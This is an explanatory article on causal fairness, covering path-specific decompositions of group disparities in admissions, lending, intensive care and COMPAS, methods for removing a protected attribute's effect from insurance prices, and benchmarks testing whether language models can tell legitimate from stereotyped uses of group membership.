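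Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators the diagram includes. In the version of the example where the model penalizes breaks from education, adding breaks to the diagram removes the direct effect. The university has done nothing differently, and its legal position can't depend on how many variables an auditor chose to include.

A causally indirect effect can legally be direct discrimination. Pregnancy in *Dekker* and the name of a girls' school both mediate between sex and the decision, yet rejecting someone for either can be direct sex discrimination in the EU. Some causally direct effects are lawful, such as the extra points that a US lender's sound scoring system may give older applicants.

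An employer in court has to produce evidence that a practice is a business necessity, while an analyst doing causal work only has to declare that a variable or path belongs to the business necessity set. An applicant who claims disparate impact doesn't have to prove that sex caused the feature that counted against her, so either a spurious or a causal gap can support her claim. This is a good reason to judge the spurious effect separately, as Plečko and Bareinboim do, instead of ignoring it.

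### Mortgages and intensive care

In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) broke down racial gaps in the Adult census data and in 466,566 Washington State home-loan records from 2016. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the gap favours the group named first.

| Groups and outcome | Overall gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
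|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and non-white people, income above $50,000 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| White and non-white applicants, loan accepted | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Non-Asian and Asian applicants, loan accepted | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The last row shows that lenders accepted Asian and other applicants at almost the same rate, so a check for demographic parity would find very little disparity. The decomposition suggests that Asian applicants faced a 3-point direct disadvantage, but differences in their circumstances nearly offset it.

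The direct effect estimated in the mortgage analysis is a reason to investigate the lenders, but it isn't a reliable estimate of their bias. The only mediators in the analysis were income and loan amount. Lenders also look at credit history and existing debts, and any racial difference in those would appear as part of the direct effect. The researchers also classed loan type as a confounder, which assumes that an applicant's race doesn't influence the type of loan they apply for.

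*Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (Zhang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests a more specific path. It examines how race affects the use of invasive ventilation through oxygen measurements, separately from its effects through other aspects of a patient's condition. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen with a sensor on the skin and tends to read too high for people with dark skin, so doctors who rely on it may underestimate how much help a Black patient needs with breathing. The paper compares the expected treatment of Black patients with what it would have been if their oxygen measurements had been those of white patients and their other test results had stayed the same.

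The study used 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the US and 4,897 from a single Boston hospital. The path through oxygen measurements made Black patients only slightly less likely to receive ventilation, by 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 in Boston. It had more effect on how long ventilation lasted, adding 2.3 hours in the national data and 7.4 hours in Boston. The researchers suggest that when doctors decide whether to ventilate, they may consider enough other information to make up for a misleading oxygen reading.

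These hours reflect some real differences between patients as well as the device's error, because the path also includes the more accurate oxygen level from a blood sample. The estimate would also be wrong if a hidden factor affected both the oxygen measurements and the other test results. This is a serious concern in intensive care, where a worsening infection could easily affect both. Leaving out the other test results, as some earlier work did, could reverse the direction of the estimated disparity.

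### Bounds when hidden causes remain

When an effect is not identifiable, an auditor can try to find a range for it. Rho and colleagues start with the diagrams that fit both the data and what they already know about the variables. They then repeatedly draw possible hidden causes, and rules for how those causes work, that are consistent with the observations. Each draw gives one value for the path effect, and the method reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of these values. The hidden causes need only a limited number of values to represent every possibility, and 17 are enough for four linked yes-or-no variables.

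Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores, counting any score above 5 as high. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. They put the direct and indirect effects of race at zero and the spurious effect at between 23 and 28 points. But the zeros follow from their diagram, which contains no causal path from race to the score, not even through prior offences. They built the diagram partly with a search algorithm and partly from their own assumptions.

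*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to predict reoffending, but adopted a diagram from Plečko and Bareinboim in which race does affect a defendant's number of prior offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, this diagram is more realistic, and some of the 25 points that Rho and colleagues call spurious would be indirect. The choice between the diagrams largely depends on beliefs about policing. Rho and colleagues think that a spurious effect on an algorithm's score should still count as unfair when nobody knows exactly which variables produce it, so they would not consider COMPAS fair even under their own diagram.

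The ranges for other attributes were wide. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 on the chance of a high score was between −24 points and zero. The indirect effect of being male was between −6 and 17 points, so the method could not determine whether it raised or lowered scores. These ranges leave out 5 per cent of the draws, so they are not guaranteed bounds. An auditor who wants something closer to a worst case can use the lowest and highest values drawn, but the range will be wider.

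Tian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *SPARC* that the usual estimates of path effects fail for medical scans, because a scan contains far too many variables for any dataset to cover their combinations.

### Can sex or race be a cause?

A common slogan in statistics is "no causation without manipulation". We know what it means to change a patient's drug dose, but it is unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's race. It might mean changing only how they look, or also their parents, neighbourhood and everything that has happened to them since birth. Each version would give a different effect, and no experiment could carry out most of them.

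Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe a partial answer, which is to study the race a decision-maker perceives. Researchers can change the name on a job application, or hide a person's appearance, and see whether the decision changes. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly separate the protected attribute from proxies such as names, which people can change.

This answer works well for direct effects. An auditor can change the sex column in a model's input and observe the new score, and can interpret the result without a theory of what sex is. The answer doesn't help with the arrow from sex to programme, because by the time someone applies, their sex has been influencing their choices for eighteen years or more. The cause and effect may not even be separate. If being a woman in a particular society partly consists of being expected to care for others, that expectation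 is part of the attribute and not simply one of its results.

Someone who rejects causal claims about sex can still use the figures of 10 and 12 points to describe how the gap divides when we compare women and men in the same programme, as Žliobaitė and colleagues did without a causal diagram. But that person cannot say how many more women would have been admitted if they had been men.

### When path rules conflict with other goals

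Even if everyone agrees on the diagram, it can be impossible to keep one path and drop another. Edström and colleagues consider an outcome that depends directly on both a protected attribute and another variable, where only the second dependence is allowed. They prove that a model can remove the attribute's direct effect and fully preserve the other variable's effect only if the two do not interact. The university example meets this condition, because applying to computing instead of medicine adds 20 points for women and men alike. The lender's records do not, because a long repayment record is worth more to younger applicants than to older ones, so no single weight can match both. The lender's conflict comes from the faulty target and would disappear if the lender could train its model on applicants' real chances of repaying.

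Nilforoshan and colleagues criticize causal definitions of fairness more broadly. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that wants both more graduates and a more diverse student body. On average, members of one racial group had fewer educational opportunities, so they were less prepared and had lower test scores. For each definition they tested, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best admissions policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy that admitted the same number of students would have produced both more graduates and more diversity, so anyone who valued both goals would have preferred it, however they weighed them.

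The researchers then proved that this happens for almost every possible population under most of the definitions, including path-specific fairness. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that a population chosen at random would practically never be an exception.

In their example, path-specific fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, as in a lottery. To see why, suppose there are only two test scores, and the college admits 90 per cent of high scorers and 30 per cent of low scorers. It disallows the effect of race on scores through unequal access to coaching. Suppose also that half of the high scorers in one group would have scored low if they had had the other group's access. The college would then have admitted 60 per cent of that group's high scorers instead of 90 per cent. The rule requires these two rates to be equal, which is possible only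 if the college admits high and low scorers at the same rate. When the researchers considered adding age, which race does not affect, the rule allowed the college to select by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result applies only if the rule requires the effect to be zero for applicants with each combination of observed features, rather than only on average across broader groups. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that policies satisfying the weaker rule are still typically worse than an alternative. They also give an exception to the lottery result. If belonging to the other group would change every applicant's score by the same number of points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting cutoffs that differ by that number. They think such uniform effects are unusual.

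The theorem also assumes that the people judging the policy care only about its results and agree on how to rank applicants within each group. It doesn't cover people who think it wrong to reject students because of a biased test, even when rejecting them would lead to more graduates and more diversity. The better policies may also be unlawful, because they generally set a separate cutoff for each group. US universities can't do that by race since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard.

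The criticism is most convincing against decision rules that enforce a causal definition regardless of the consequences, but much weaker against using path effects to find the source of a gap. If a hospital learned that misleading oxygen readings were keeping Black patients on ventilators longer, for example, it could buy better oximeters. This would remove the disallowed effect without making anyone's treatment worse.

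## Building a model that keeps the justified use and drops the other

A hospital can replace misleading oximeters, but a lender or insurer often can't remove a disallowed effect at its source and must remove it from the model instead. The company can omit the attribute, train with the attribute and then average it out, adjust the features on disallowed paths, or penalise the model for differences that accepted features don't explain. These methods can give very different results on the same data.

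Suppose an EU insurer with 100 customers accepts smoking as a good reason to charge more. Since *Test-Achats*, it has had to charge women and men the same.

| Customers | Number | Expected yearly cost of each (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Women who don't smoke | 42 | 100 |
| Men who don't smoke | 18 | 120 |
| Women who smoke | 8 | 180 |
| Men who smoke | 32 | 200 |

Together they cost €14,200. Men cost €58.40 more than women on average. Of this, €38.40 arises because more of the men smoke, and the other €20 is the difference between a man and a woman with the same smoking status. The insurer wants its prices to reflect the €38.40 but not the €20.

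### Omitting the attribute

The simplest method is to train an unaware model, which requires no data on anyone's sex. Non-smokers then pay €106 and smokers €196. Smoking adds €90 to the price but only €80 to anyone's costs. The extra €10 is omitted-variable bias, because 80 per cent of smokers are men, compared with 30 per cent of non-smokers. The eight women who smoke are overcharged most, paying €16 more than they cost, while the men who smoke pay €4 less.

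Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compared several methods on two sets of motor policies. In the larger set, of 100,000 policies, a model that used sex charged women less than men on average. When the researchers removed sex, the model charged women more on average. They attribute this to age, which partly took over the role of sex. Removing sex also meant that XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, could give nearly identical customers very different prices.

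### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

The usual remedy for omitted-variable bias is to include the omitted variable. An insurer can include sex when training the model and still set prices without using the customer's sex.

1. Fit a model to all the features, including sex. It estimates *μ*(*x*, *d*), the expected cost of a customer with features *x* and sex *d*.
2. Calculate two costs for each customer, one as a woman and one as a man, with all other features unchanged.
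3. Charge a weighted average of the two, with the same weights for every customer.

The averaged price and the unaware price differ only in these weights:

averaged price(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × *P*\*(*d*),

unaware price(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *d*) × *P*(*d* | *x*).

The unaware price weights the two costs by the proportions of women and men among people with features *x*, so it contains an implicit guess at the customer's sex. The averaged price uses fixed weights *P*\*, usually the proportions in the whole portfolio. Here both weights are one half, so non-smokers pay €110 and smokers €190. Smoking now adds the correct €80, the insurer still collects €14,200, and men pay €38.40 more than women on average.

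Every woman now pays €10 more than she costs, and every man pays €10 less than he costs, whether or not they smoke. Women pay €120 more in total than under the unaware model, because 42 of them pay €4 more and eight pay €6 less. Averaging corrects the price of smoking, but doing so can raise the total paid by the group that costs less.

Boonen and colleagues credit averaging to the economists Pope and Sydnor (2011). In a linear model, averaging gives everyone the average value of the attribute. If the data record women as 0 and men as 1, the insurer enters 0.5 for every customer. Lindholm and colleagues (2022) defined the averaged price for models of any form and called it the discrimination-free premium. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) says that averaging removes both the direct and the indirect effects of the attribute.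 But the only indirect effect it removes is the one that passes through proxies, so men still pay more on average because more of them smoke.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* arrives at the same formula by a different route. It looks for a model in which the protected attribute has no influence and the other features together keep the influence they had in the full model. One of its measures of influence is the marginal direct effect, which for a change in the features from *x* to *x*′ is

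*E*[*μ*(*x*′, *D*) − *μ*(*x*, *D*)],

where *D* is a sex drawn at random, independently of the features. For smoking, this is €80. The averaged price is itself an average over random draws of *D*, so a change in the features always has the same effect on it as on this average of the full model.

The paper tests averaging on artificial data in which one feature becomes increasingly correlated with the protected attribute. As the correlation grew, the unaware model relied more on that feature, while the averaged model's use of it stayed the same. Some methods that enforce equal outcomes or error rates began to use a feature that had no effect on the outcome, because doing so offset the group difference created by a useful feature. In tests on COMPAS, German credit and Adult census data, most competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, but they were less accurate,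 and they either used the attribute directly or changed how much the correlated features mattered. All these tests used logistic regression, so they are weaker evidence about complex models.

Averaging does not fully correct a faulty target. If the invented lender averaged out age with equal weights, applicants with short repayment records would score 50 and those with long ones 75. Older applicants would lead by 10 points on average, more than the unaware model's 6 but less than the 12 they should have. If the lender knew that its staff had treated younger applicants fairly, it could put all the weight on them and score everyone as if they were under 62. The scores would then be 60 and 90, which are the true chances of repaying. The formula lets the lender choose the weights, but the lender would need evidence from outside its records to know which group to use.

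The insurer needs to know the sex of the customers in its training data, but not of new customers. It also needs enough women and men with each combination of features. The estimated cost of women who smoke makes up half of the averaged price for smokers, but there are only eight such women. If that estimate is €20 too high, every smoker's averaged price rises by €10, whereas the unaware price would rise by only €4.

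### When averaged prices do not cover the costs

Averaging collected the right total because smoking adds the same amount to costs for both sexes. If men who smoke cost €220 instead of €200, the averaged price for smokers becomes €200, and the insurer collects €14,600 against costs of €14,840. The shortfall arises because the averaged price gives men and women equal weight, although four-fifths of smokers are men and smoking now adds more to men's costs than to women's.

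The insurer could raise every price by 1.6 per cent, to €111.81 for non-smokers and €203.29 for smokers. It could instead increase the weight on men from 50 to 58.6 per cent, which gives almost the same prices. Either correction covers the costs without using smoking as a sign of sex.

Autocalibration, a common actuarial correction, would undo the averaging. It adjusts prices so that customers who pay the same price cost the insurer that much on average. Non-smokers cost an average of €106 and smokers now cost €212, so autocalibration would replace the averaged prices with the unaware ones.

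Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, propose a stricter condition. Prices are multicalibrated if, among customers who pay the same price, the average cost equals that price in each group as well as overall. For this insurer, this would require charging women and men different prices. Denuit and colleagues prove that when an insurer may not use the attribute, multicalibration is possible only if the attribute doesn't help predict costs once the price is known. They recommend the method for sensitive features that an insurer may lawfully use, such as disability.

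Their algorithm sorts policies into ten price bands and calculates the average difference between claims and price for each group in each band. It moves prices by a fifth of that difference and repeats the process until the changes are negligible. Where a group has few policies in a band, the algorithm relies more on the average for the whole band.

Denuit and colleagues tested the algorithm on 677,991 French motor policies. Autocalibration reduced deviance, a measure of prediction error, from 36,311 to 33,883, and multicalibration reduced it to 33,780. Correcting the overall price levels therefore accounted for 96 per cent of the improvement. The Gini coefficient, which measures how well prices rank customers by risk, rose from 0.578 to 0.724 with autocalibration, but only to 0.688 with multicalibration. The "sensitive" feature was the age of the vehicle, so the test shows that the algorithm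 works but gives little evidence of its effect on a protected group.

### Adjusting selected paths

Averaging out the protected attribute doesn't correct other features that discrimination has affected. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* gives the example of a loan applicant's salary, which may reflect both skill and an employer's discrimination. Suppose women earn €4,000 less than equally skilled men, and a lender's model gives one point for every €1,000 of salary. Women would still score 4 points lower than equally skilled men if the lender averaged out sex. The lender can remove this difference by adjusting the path from sex through salary to the score.

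1. Draw a causal diagram and mark the disallowed paths.
2. Fit an equation for each feature on those paths, such as one that predicts salary from skill and sex.
3. Remove the estimated effect of sex from each applicant's salary, leaving the rest unchanged.
4. Recalculate any features that depend on salary, and then calculate the score.

Chiappa and Gillam's method takes one group as the reference. If that group is men, the lender adds €4,000 to each woman's salary. Nested averaging, proposed in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability*, uses the average of the two groups, so the lender adds €2,000 for women and subtracts €2,000 for men. Both methods remove the 4-point difference, and the scores they give each person differ by 2 points. The paper shows that in linear models, nested averaging predicts the recorded outcomes at least as accurately as the reference-group method. Here the reference-group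 method's mean squared error would be higher by 2², or 4.

Path adjustment requires more information than averaging does. The lender needs a causal diagram it can defend, and it must know the sex of every new applicant to determine whose salary to raise. The adjustment can also make predictions worse. A woman whose employer underpays her has less money for repayments, so adding €4,000 to her salary may overstate what she can afford. The method makes more sense in hiring, where a past salary is at most a sign of skill.

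Path-specific methods leave effects along the allowed paths intact. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability* criticises them for setting no limit on these effects, because a feature on an allowed path can then substitute for the attribute, as neighbourhood did in redlining.

A cruder method, used by Boonen and colleagues, removes the link with sex from every feature by regressing each one on sex and keeping only the part that sex doesn't predict. In the smoking example, 16 per cent of women and 64 per cent of men smoke, so the model would use how far each customer departs from the rate for their sex. A woman who doesn't smoke would pay €129.20, and a man who doesn't smoke €90.80. Women and men would both pay €142 on average, but the method would remove the justified €38.40 difference along with the €20. Among people with the same smoking status, men would pay €38.40 less despite costing more.

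In the motor data, this method brought women's and men's average prices closest together. Boonen and colleagues take that as a sign that the underlying risks are about equal after adjusting for observable factors. The inference is weak because, in a linear model, the method makes the averages equal whatever the risks are, as it does in the smoking example, where men cost far more.

### Penalising only the unexplained difference

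A builder can also change what the model tries to achieve in training. Models usually minimise prediction error, and a penalty adds a second term:

prediction error + *λ* × unexplained difference between groups.

A larger *λ* reduces the difference further but makes the model less accurate. Dutta and colleagues developed penalties that exclude any difference arising from features the builder exempts as a business necessity. They measure the difference with information theory. In a simpler version, the insurer squares the difference between women's and men's average prices for each smoking status and averages the results. The method requires customers' sex in training and a list of exempt features.

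With smoking exempt and a very large *λ*, women and men with the same smoking status must pay the same. The most accurate prices that meet this condition are €106 and €196, the same as if the insurer had omitted sex. The penalty does not prevent the model from using smoking as a proxy for sex.

The penalty is more useful against features that are not exempt. If the insurer recorded first names, an unaware model could use them as a proxy for sex and charge men €20 more. The penalty would push the weight on names towards zero. It would also reduce the weight on any legitimate predictor missing from the exempt list, such as distance driven in car insurance, so the list must be chosen as carefully as the explanatory variables in an audit.

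| Method | When the insurer needs customers' sex | Price for non-smokers (€) | Price for smokers (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit sex | Never | 106 | 196 |
| Average it out | In training | 110 | 190 |
| Remove every feature's link with sex | In training and when setting prices | Women 129.20, men 90.80 | Women 209.20, men 170.80 |
| Penalise differences that smoking does not explain | In training | 106 | 196 |

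For this insurer, averaging is the only one of these methods that both keeps the €38.40 and drops the €20.

### Averaging with privatised attributes

Zhang and colleagues show how an insurer can calculate averaged prices without seeing anyone's protected attribute. A trusted third party holds a privatised version of the attribute, in which each person's record is correct only with a known probability, such as 0.9. The insurer sends its features and claims to the third party, which trains the model and returns the prices.

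Ignoring the deliberate errors would bring back part of the proxy effect. If each record is correct with a probability of 0.9, the ten or so smokers recorded as women would include about three men. An insurer that treated the records as correct would charge about €108 and €193, almost halfway back to the unaware prices.

Zhang and colleagues correct for this by reweighting. They fit one model for women and one for men, and each customer contributes to both. At a probability of 0.9, someone recorded as a woman counts as 1.125 customers in the women's model and −0.125 in the men's. These weights recover the smokers' true average costs of €180 and €200. At a probability of 0.7, the weights are 1.75 and −0.75, which magnify chance variation in the claims.

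In a simulation with 5,000 customers, the estimates were slightly worse at 0.8 than at 0.9, and much worse at 0.7. Errors also grew with noise in tests on 1,338 US health-insurance records. A third party that doesn't know the probability has to estimate it, and guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high. In the health data, its estimates of the probability were too low at all three noise levels.

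The correction assumes that errors in the attribute are unrelated to customers' features and claims. That is true of noise added at random, but probably not when an insurer infers race from surnames and addresses, because those errors vary by neighbourhood.

### Discrimination-insensitive prices

Insurers often add a loading to the expected cost to cover the risk of unusually large claims, and this loading can also depend on a protected attribute. In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) measure a price's sensitivity to the attribute by how fast the price changes when the attribute's numerical values are stretched slightly. They look for the smallest change to the probabilities behind the price that brings this sensitivity to zero.

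The method was tested on a simulated motor insurance portfolio of 500,000 customers, with sex and marital status as the protected attributes. The price was the expected claim plus a fifth of the average claim in the worst 10 per cent of cases. The method reduced total sensitivity from 3.07 to 0. Removing only the sensitivity to sex raised the sensitivity to marital status from 1.39 to 1.65, so dealing with one attribute at a time is risky.

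Sometimes no solution exists, for instance when the price is the expected cost and claims follow a linear model, as in the smoking example. If several protected attributes make a solution impossible, Miao and Pesenti find a separate solution for each and combine them. In the simulation, this compromise left a total sensitivity of 1.64.

The method does little about proxies because it keeps the expected cost for each set of features at its unaware value, so only the loading can change. In the smoking example, the insurer would still add the loading to prices of €106 and €196. The result also depends on how the insurer codes the attribute. Recording women and men as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 1 changes the measured sensitivity, even though the customers are the same.

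### Do fairness constraints treat people by group?

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) argued in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that a model can involve disparate treatment even if it uses the protected attribute only in training, contrary to what many developers assume. If the other features reveal the attribute, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and adjust people's scores accordingly. They gave an artificial example in which a model used hair length as a substitute for sex. They also proved that the most accurate way to keep the difference in approval rates within a given limit is to set a separate cutoff for each group, so training a model for both accuracy and equal approval rates favors imitating separate cutoffs.

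The smoking insurer could end up doing the same. Suppose it removes the sex column but keeps first names that reveal every customer's sex, and penalises any difference between women's and men's average prices, with no exemption for smoking. The most accurate prices are then €129.20 and €209.20 for people with women's names, and €90.80 and €170.80 for people with men's names, the same as under the method that used sex openly.

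Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), looked for this behaviour in neural networks that classify photographs of celebrities. They trained networks on 72 pairs of a target and a protected attribute, such as smiling and sex, using twelve strengths of fairness penalty for each pair. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could recover the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of the 72 experiments, stronger penalties were associated with more accurate recovery, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the target was whether a person looked attractive, the accuracy of recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 per cent.

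The researchers also built a network with two outputs, or heads. One predicts the target and the other predicts the group. The final score is

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *a*₁*g*(*x*) + *a*₂,

where *f* is the score for the target, *g* is the prediction of the group, and *a*₁ sets the size of the group adjustment. This network plainly adjusts people's scores by their inferred group. It reproduced the decisions of the penalised networks about as well as retraining a penalised network from a different random start did. When the researchers replaced each person's group prediction with a typical value for the other group, up to 30 per cent of the decisions on attractiveness changed, compared with about 7 per cent from retraining alone.

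Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such methods are likely to be unlawful in many settings under US law. Title VII has banned different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests since 1991, even as a remedy for past disadvantage. They have good evidence that these networks treat groups differently, but sex is unusually easy to infer from photographs. For smiling, where the penalty had reduced the gap only slightly, they could not tell whether disparate treatment was occurring. They accept that not every method for demographic parity has this problem, and they note that EU law gives more room to correct indirect discrimination.

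The objection is weaker against averaging. An averaged price has no hidden adjustment for a customer's inferred sex, because the weights are the same for everyone. Averaging also doesn't aim for equal results, and in the smoking example it raised women's total bill. But the insurer used sex in training. A US lender that wanted to average over sex or race would have to consider whether the CFPB's ban on using them as variables in a scoring system also covers a variable that is used in training but averaged out before anyone is scored.

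### Checks on the finished model

A model can be accurate overall and wrong about one group, so the insurer should compare prices with claims separately for women and men in each price band. With averaged prices, the comparison should show women paying €10 more than their claims cost in both bands, and men €10 less. Under the unaware model, women who don't smoke overpay by €6 and women who smoke by €16. If the gap varies between bands, either a feature is still acting as a proxy for sex or its true effect differs between the sexes, as when male smokers cost €220. The invented lender can't run this check on its faulty records, but it could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay.

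The insurer should also check for remaining proxy use by comparing each feature's effect on the price with its effect in the full model. A smoking surcharge of €90 instead of €80 would show that the averaging had failed. This comparison should use the formula that actually sets the prices. Denuit and colleagues note that insurers usually charge according to a simpler formula than their best estimate of costs, and dropping a feature can shift its effect onto the others.

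Averages for whole groups don't show who gains and who loses. In the larger set of motor policies, Boonen and colleagues found that young women paid more than the full model's estimate of their costs and young men paid less, both when they omitted sex and when they averaged it out. In the smaller set, of 17,001 policies, the main transfer under most methods was from younger to older customers of the same sex. Because the pattern differed between the two sets, an insurer has to compare premiums with estimated costs for its own customers.

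Customers who pay more than they cost may leave. To find them, Boonen and colleagues divide the full model's price for each customer by the new price, rank customers by this ratio, and compare actual claims along the ranking. Customers with the lowest ratios are overpaying most. If 20 of the 42 non-smoking women left the insurer in the smoking example, it would lose €200 a year, because each had paid €10 more than she cost. Men would then make up 62.5 per cent of its customers, and updating the weights would raise the averaged prices to €112.50 for non-smokers and €192.50 for smokers, which might drive away more women.

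The insurer should therefore track its customer mix and claims, and repeat all these checks whenever either changes noticeably. It should also repeat them after every retraining, because a routine update that matches each price band to its recent claims would bring back the €90 surcharge for smoking.

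## Legitimate and stereotyped uses of group membership in language models

The insurer in the smoking example could decide once how its model should treat sex, because the model had a single target and the insurer knew every feature. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, does many jobs. It may translate a letter, answer a legal question or rank job applicants, and a person's sex can be decisive for one task and irrelevant to another. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) gives two examples. After "The king laughed because", the next word should probably be "he". After "The salesperson laughed because", nothing indicates whether the person is a man or a woman, so a model that gives "he" a much higher probability than "she" is relying on a stereotype.

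A language model has to separate justified from unjustified uses of a protected attribute for each question. Nobody can sort words into allowed and disallowed features in advance, because "king" is good evidence of sex in a story about a royal family but not in a question about chess. Nor can developers delete the attribute, since names, pronouns and grammar all carry it. For example, a German translation of "the doctor" has to be either *der Arzt* (masculine) or *die Ärztin* (feminine).

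### Testing whether a model can tell the difference

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when there is good reason to. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership. A typical benchmark changes an applicant's sex or race and counts any change in the model's answer as bias. By that standard, a model would count as biased for correctly answering that the US military draft applies only to men.

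Their own suite has eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats the groups alike in the other half. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts about religion, occupations, US discrimination law and asylum. One legal question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Presbyterians, to Reform Jews or to neither, and the right answer is Reform Jews. The other four benchmarks are normative, with answers that depend on a stated value, and cover harmful assumptions, harmful phrases, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

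Each question offers two groups and a third option that treats them the same. Each letter below stands for the number of answers of one kind.

| Questions | First group | Second group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first group is the right answer | A | B | C |
| "No difference" is the right answer | D | E | F |

Wang and colleagues calculate two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C),

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

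DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly. CtxtAware falls when the model finds differences where there are none. Random guessing scores one third on both.

Neither score means much alone. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. A model that picks a group in just ten obvious cases out of the 1,000 where one group is the right answer, and always picks correctly, has a perfect CtxtAware of 1 but a DiffAware of 0.01.

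In late 2024 Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families, including GPT-4o from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 from Anthropic. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores, so more capable models were not more likely to get real differences right.

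The researchers then added general instructions, which moved the models towards more or less differentiation everywhere. Some were meant to reduce bias, including one that told the model that taking any protected characteristic into account was illegal. On the three larger models they tested, these instructions lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. They also made some factual answers wrong. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation switched to answering that neither sex was. Instructions with the opposite aim, which reminded the model that fair treatment need not be equal treatment, raised DiffAware on the normative questions but generally lowered CtxtAware.

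Low scores on the factual questions reflect errors, but low scores on the normative questions can also reflect disagreement with the benchmark. For example, one benchmark counts it as correct to say that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts because they are underrepresented in that job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many people reject this view, and they advise users to pick the benchmarks whose values they share and not to average the scores. The legal answers reflect US law at the end of 2024, so they go out of date.

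### Missing ability or a habit of equal treatment

Each question requires a model to judge both whether group membership is relevant and what follows from it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, hypothesise that models score low because they replace this hard problem with an easier rule, treating everyone the same. They call this heuristic substitution, after the psychological theory that people often answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Another possible explanation for the low scores is that models lack the knowledge to recognise real differences.

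They tested the idea by having the model first decide whether the case calls for equal treatment or for recognising a difference, and then answer the original question. Across the four normative benchmarks and ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, this two-step method had the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 comparisons with four other prompting methods.

The results are more mixed for accuracy on all the questions, including those where the groups should be treated alike. The figures below are percentages for the affirmative action benchmark.

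| Model | DiffAware, one step | DiffAware, two steps | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, two steps | Accuracy when given the right first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77 | 90 | 60 | 52 | 86 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 79 | 55 | 71 | 85 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 29 | 81 | 62 | 66 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 87 | 65 | 50 | 67 |

A model that always chose the underrepresented group would be 50 per cent accurate. GPT-5.6-Luna nearly did this, because in the first step it answered that a difference mattered for 97 per cent of the questions, when it mattered for only half. For this model and Qwen2.5-14B, the method replaced one shortcut with another. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 improved on both measures, which is better evidence of an ability that ordinary prompting had not brought out.

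The last column shows that the three larger models answered well when the researchers supplied the correct first step, but telling a model to treat the groups equally almost gives away the answer. On the benchmark about harmful phrases, GLM-5.1's accuracy rose from 56 to 82 per cent with two steps. It was still 77 per cent when the researchers deliberately supplied the wrong first step, so most of the gain cannot have come from drawing the distinction correctly.

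Zhang and colleagues also examined the neurons, the small calculating units in a network, in seven of the models. They gave each model the same question with opposite first steps and noted which neurons responded most differently. Switching off the 100 most responsive neurons in each layer lowered performance by 14 points on questions about real differences and by 20 points on questions calling for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it by at most 1.4 points. When the models answered without the first step, most of them relied more on the neurons for equal treatment. These results fit the hypothesis, but the researchers found the neurons by their response to a label in the prompt, so switching them off may partly have stopped the model from using the label.

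The study is the best recent evidence on whether debiasing instructions still backfire. Two of its follow-up prompts asked for an unbiased answer, and a third only repeated the question. After these prompts, GPT-5.6-Luna's average DiffAware fell on all four benchmarks, including from 77 to 25 per cent on affirmative action. Its CtxtAware on cultural appropriation was then 99.8 per cent, because it hardly ever singled out a group, even where it should have. GLM-5.1's DiffAware rose on two benchmarks and fell on two, so the effect isn't universal. The researchers allowed only a single token, a word or part of one, for each answer, so the results are weak evidence about models that work through a question before answering it.

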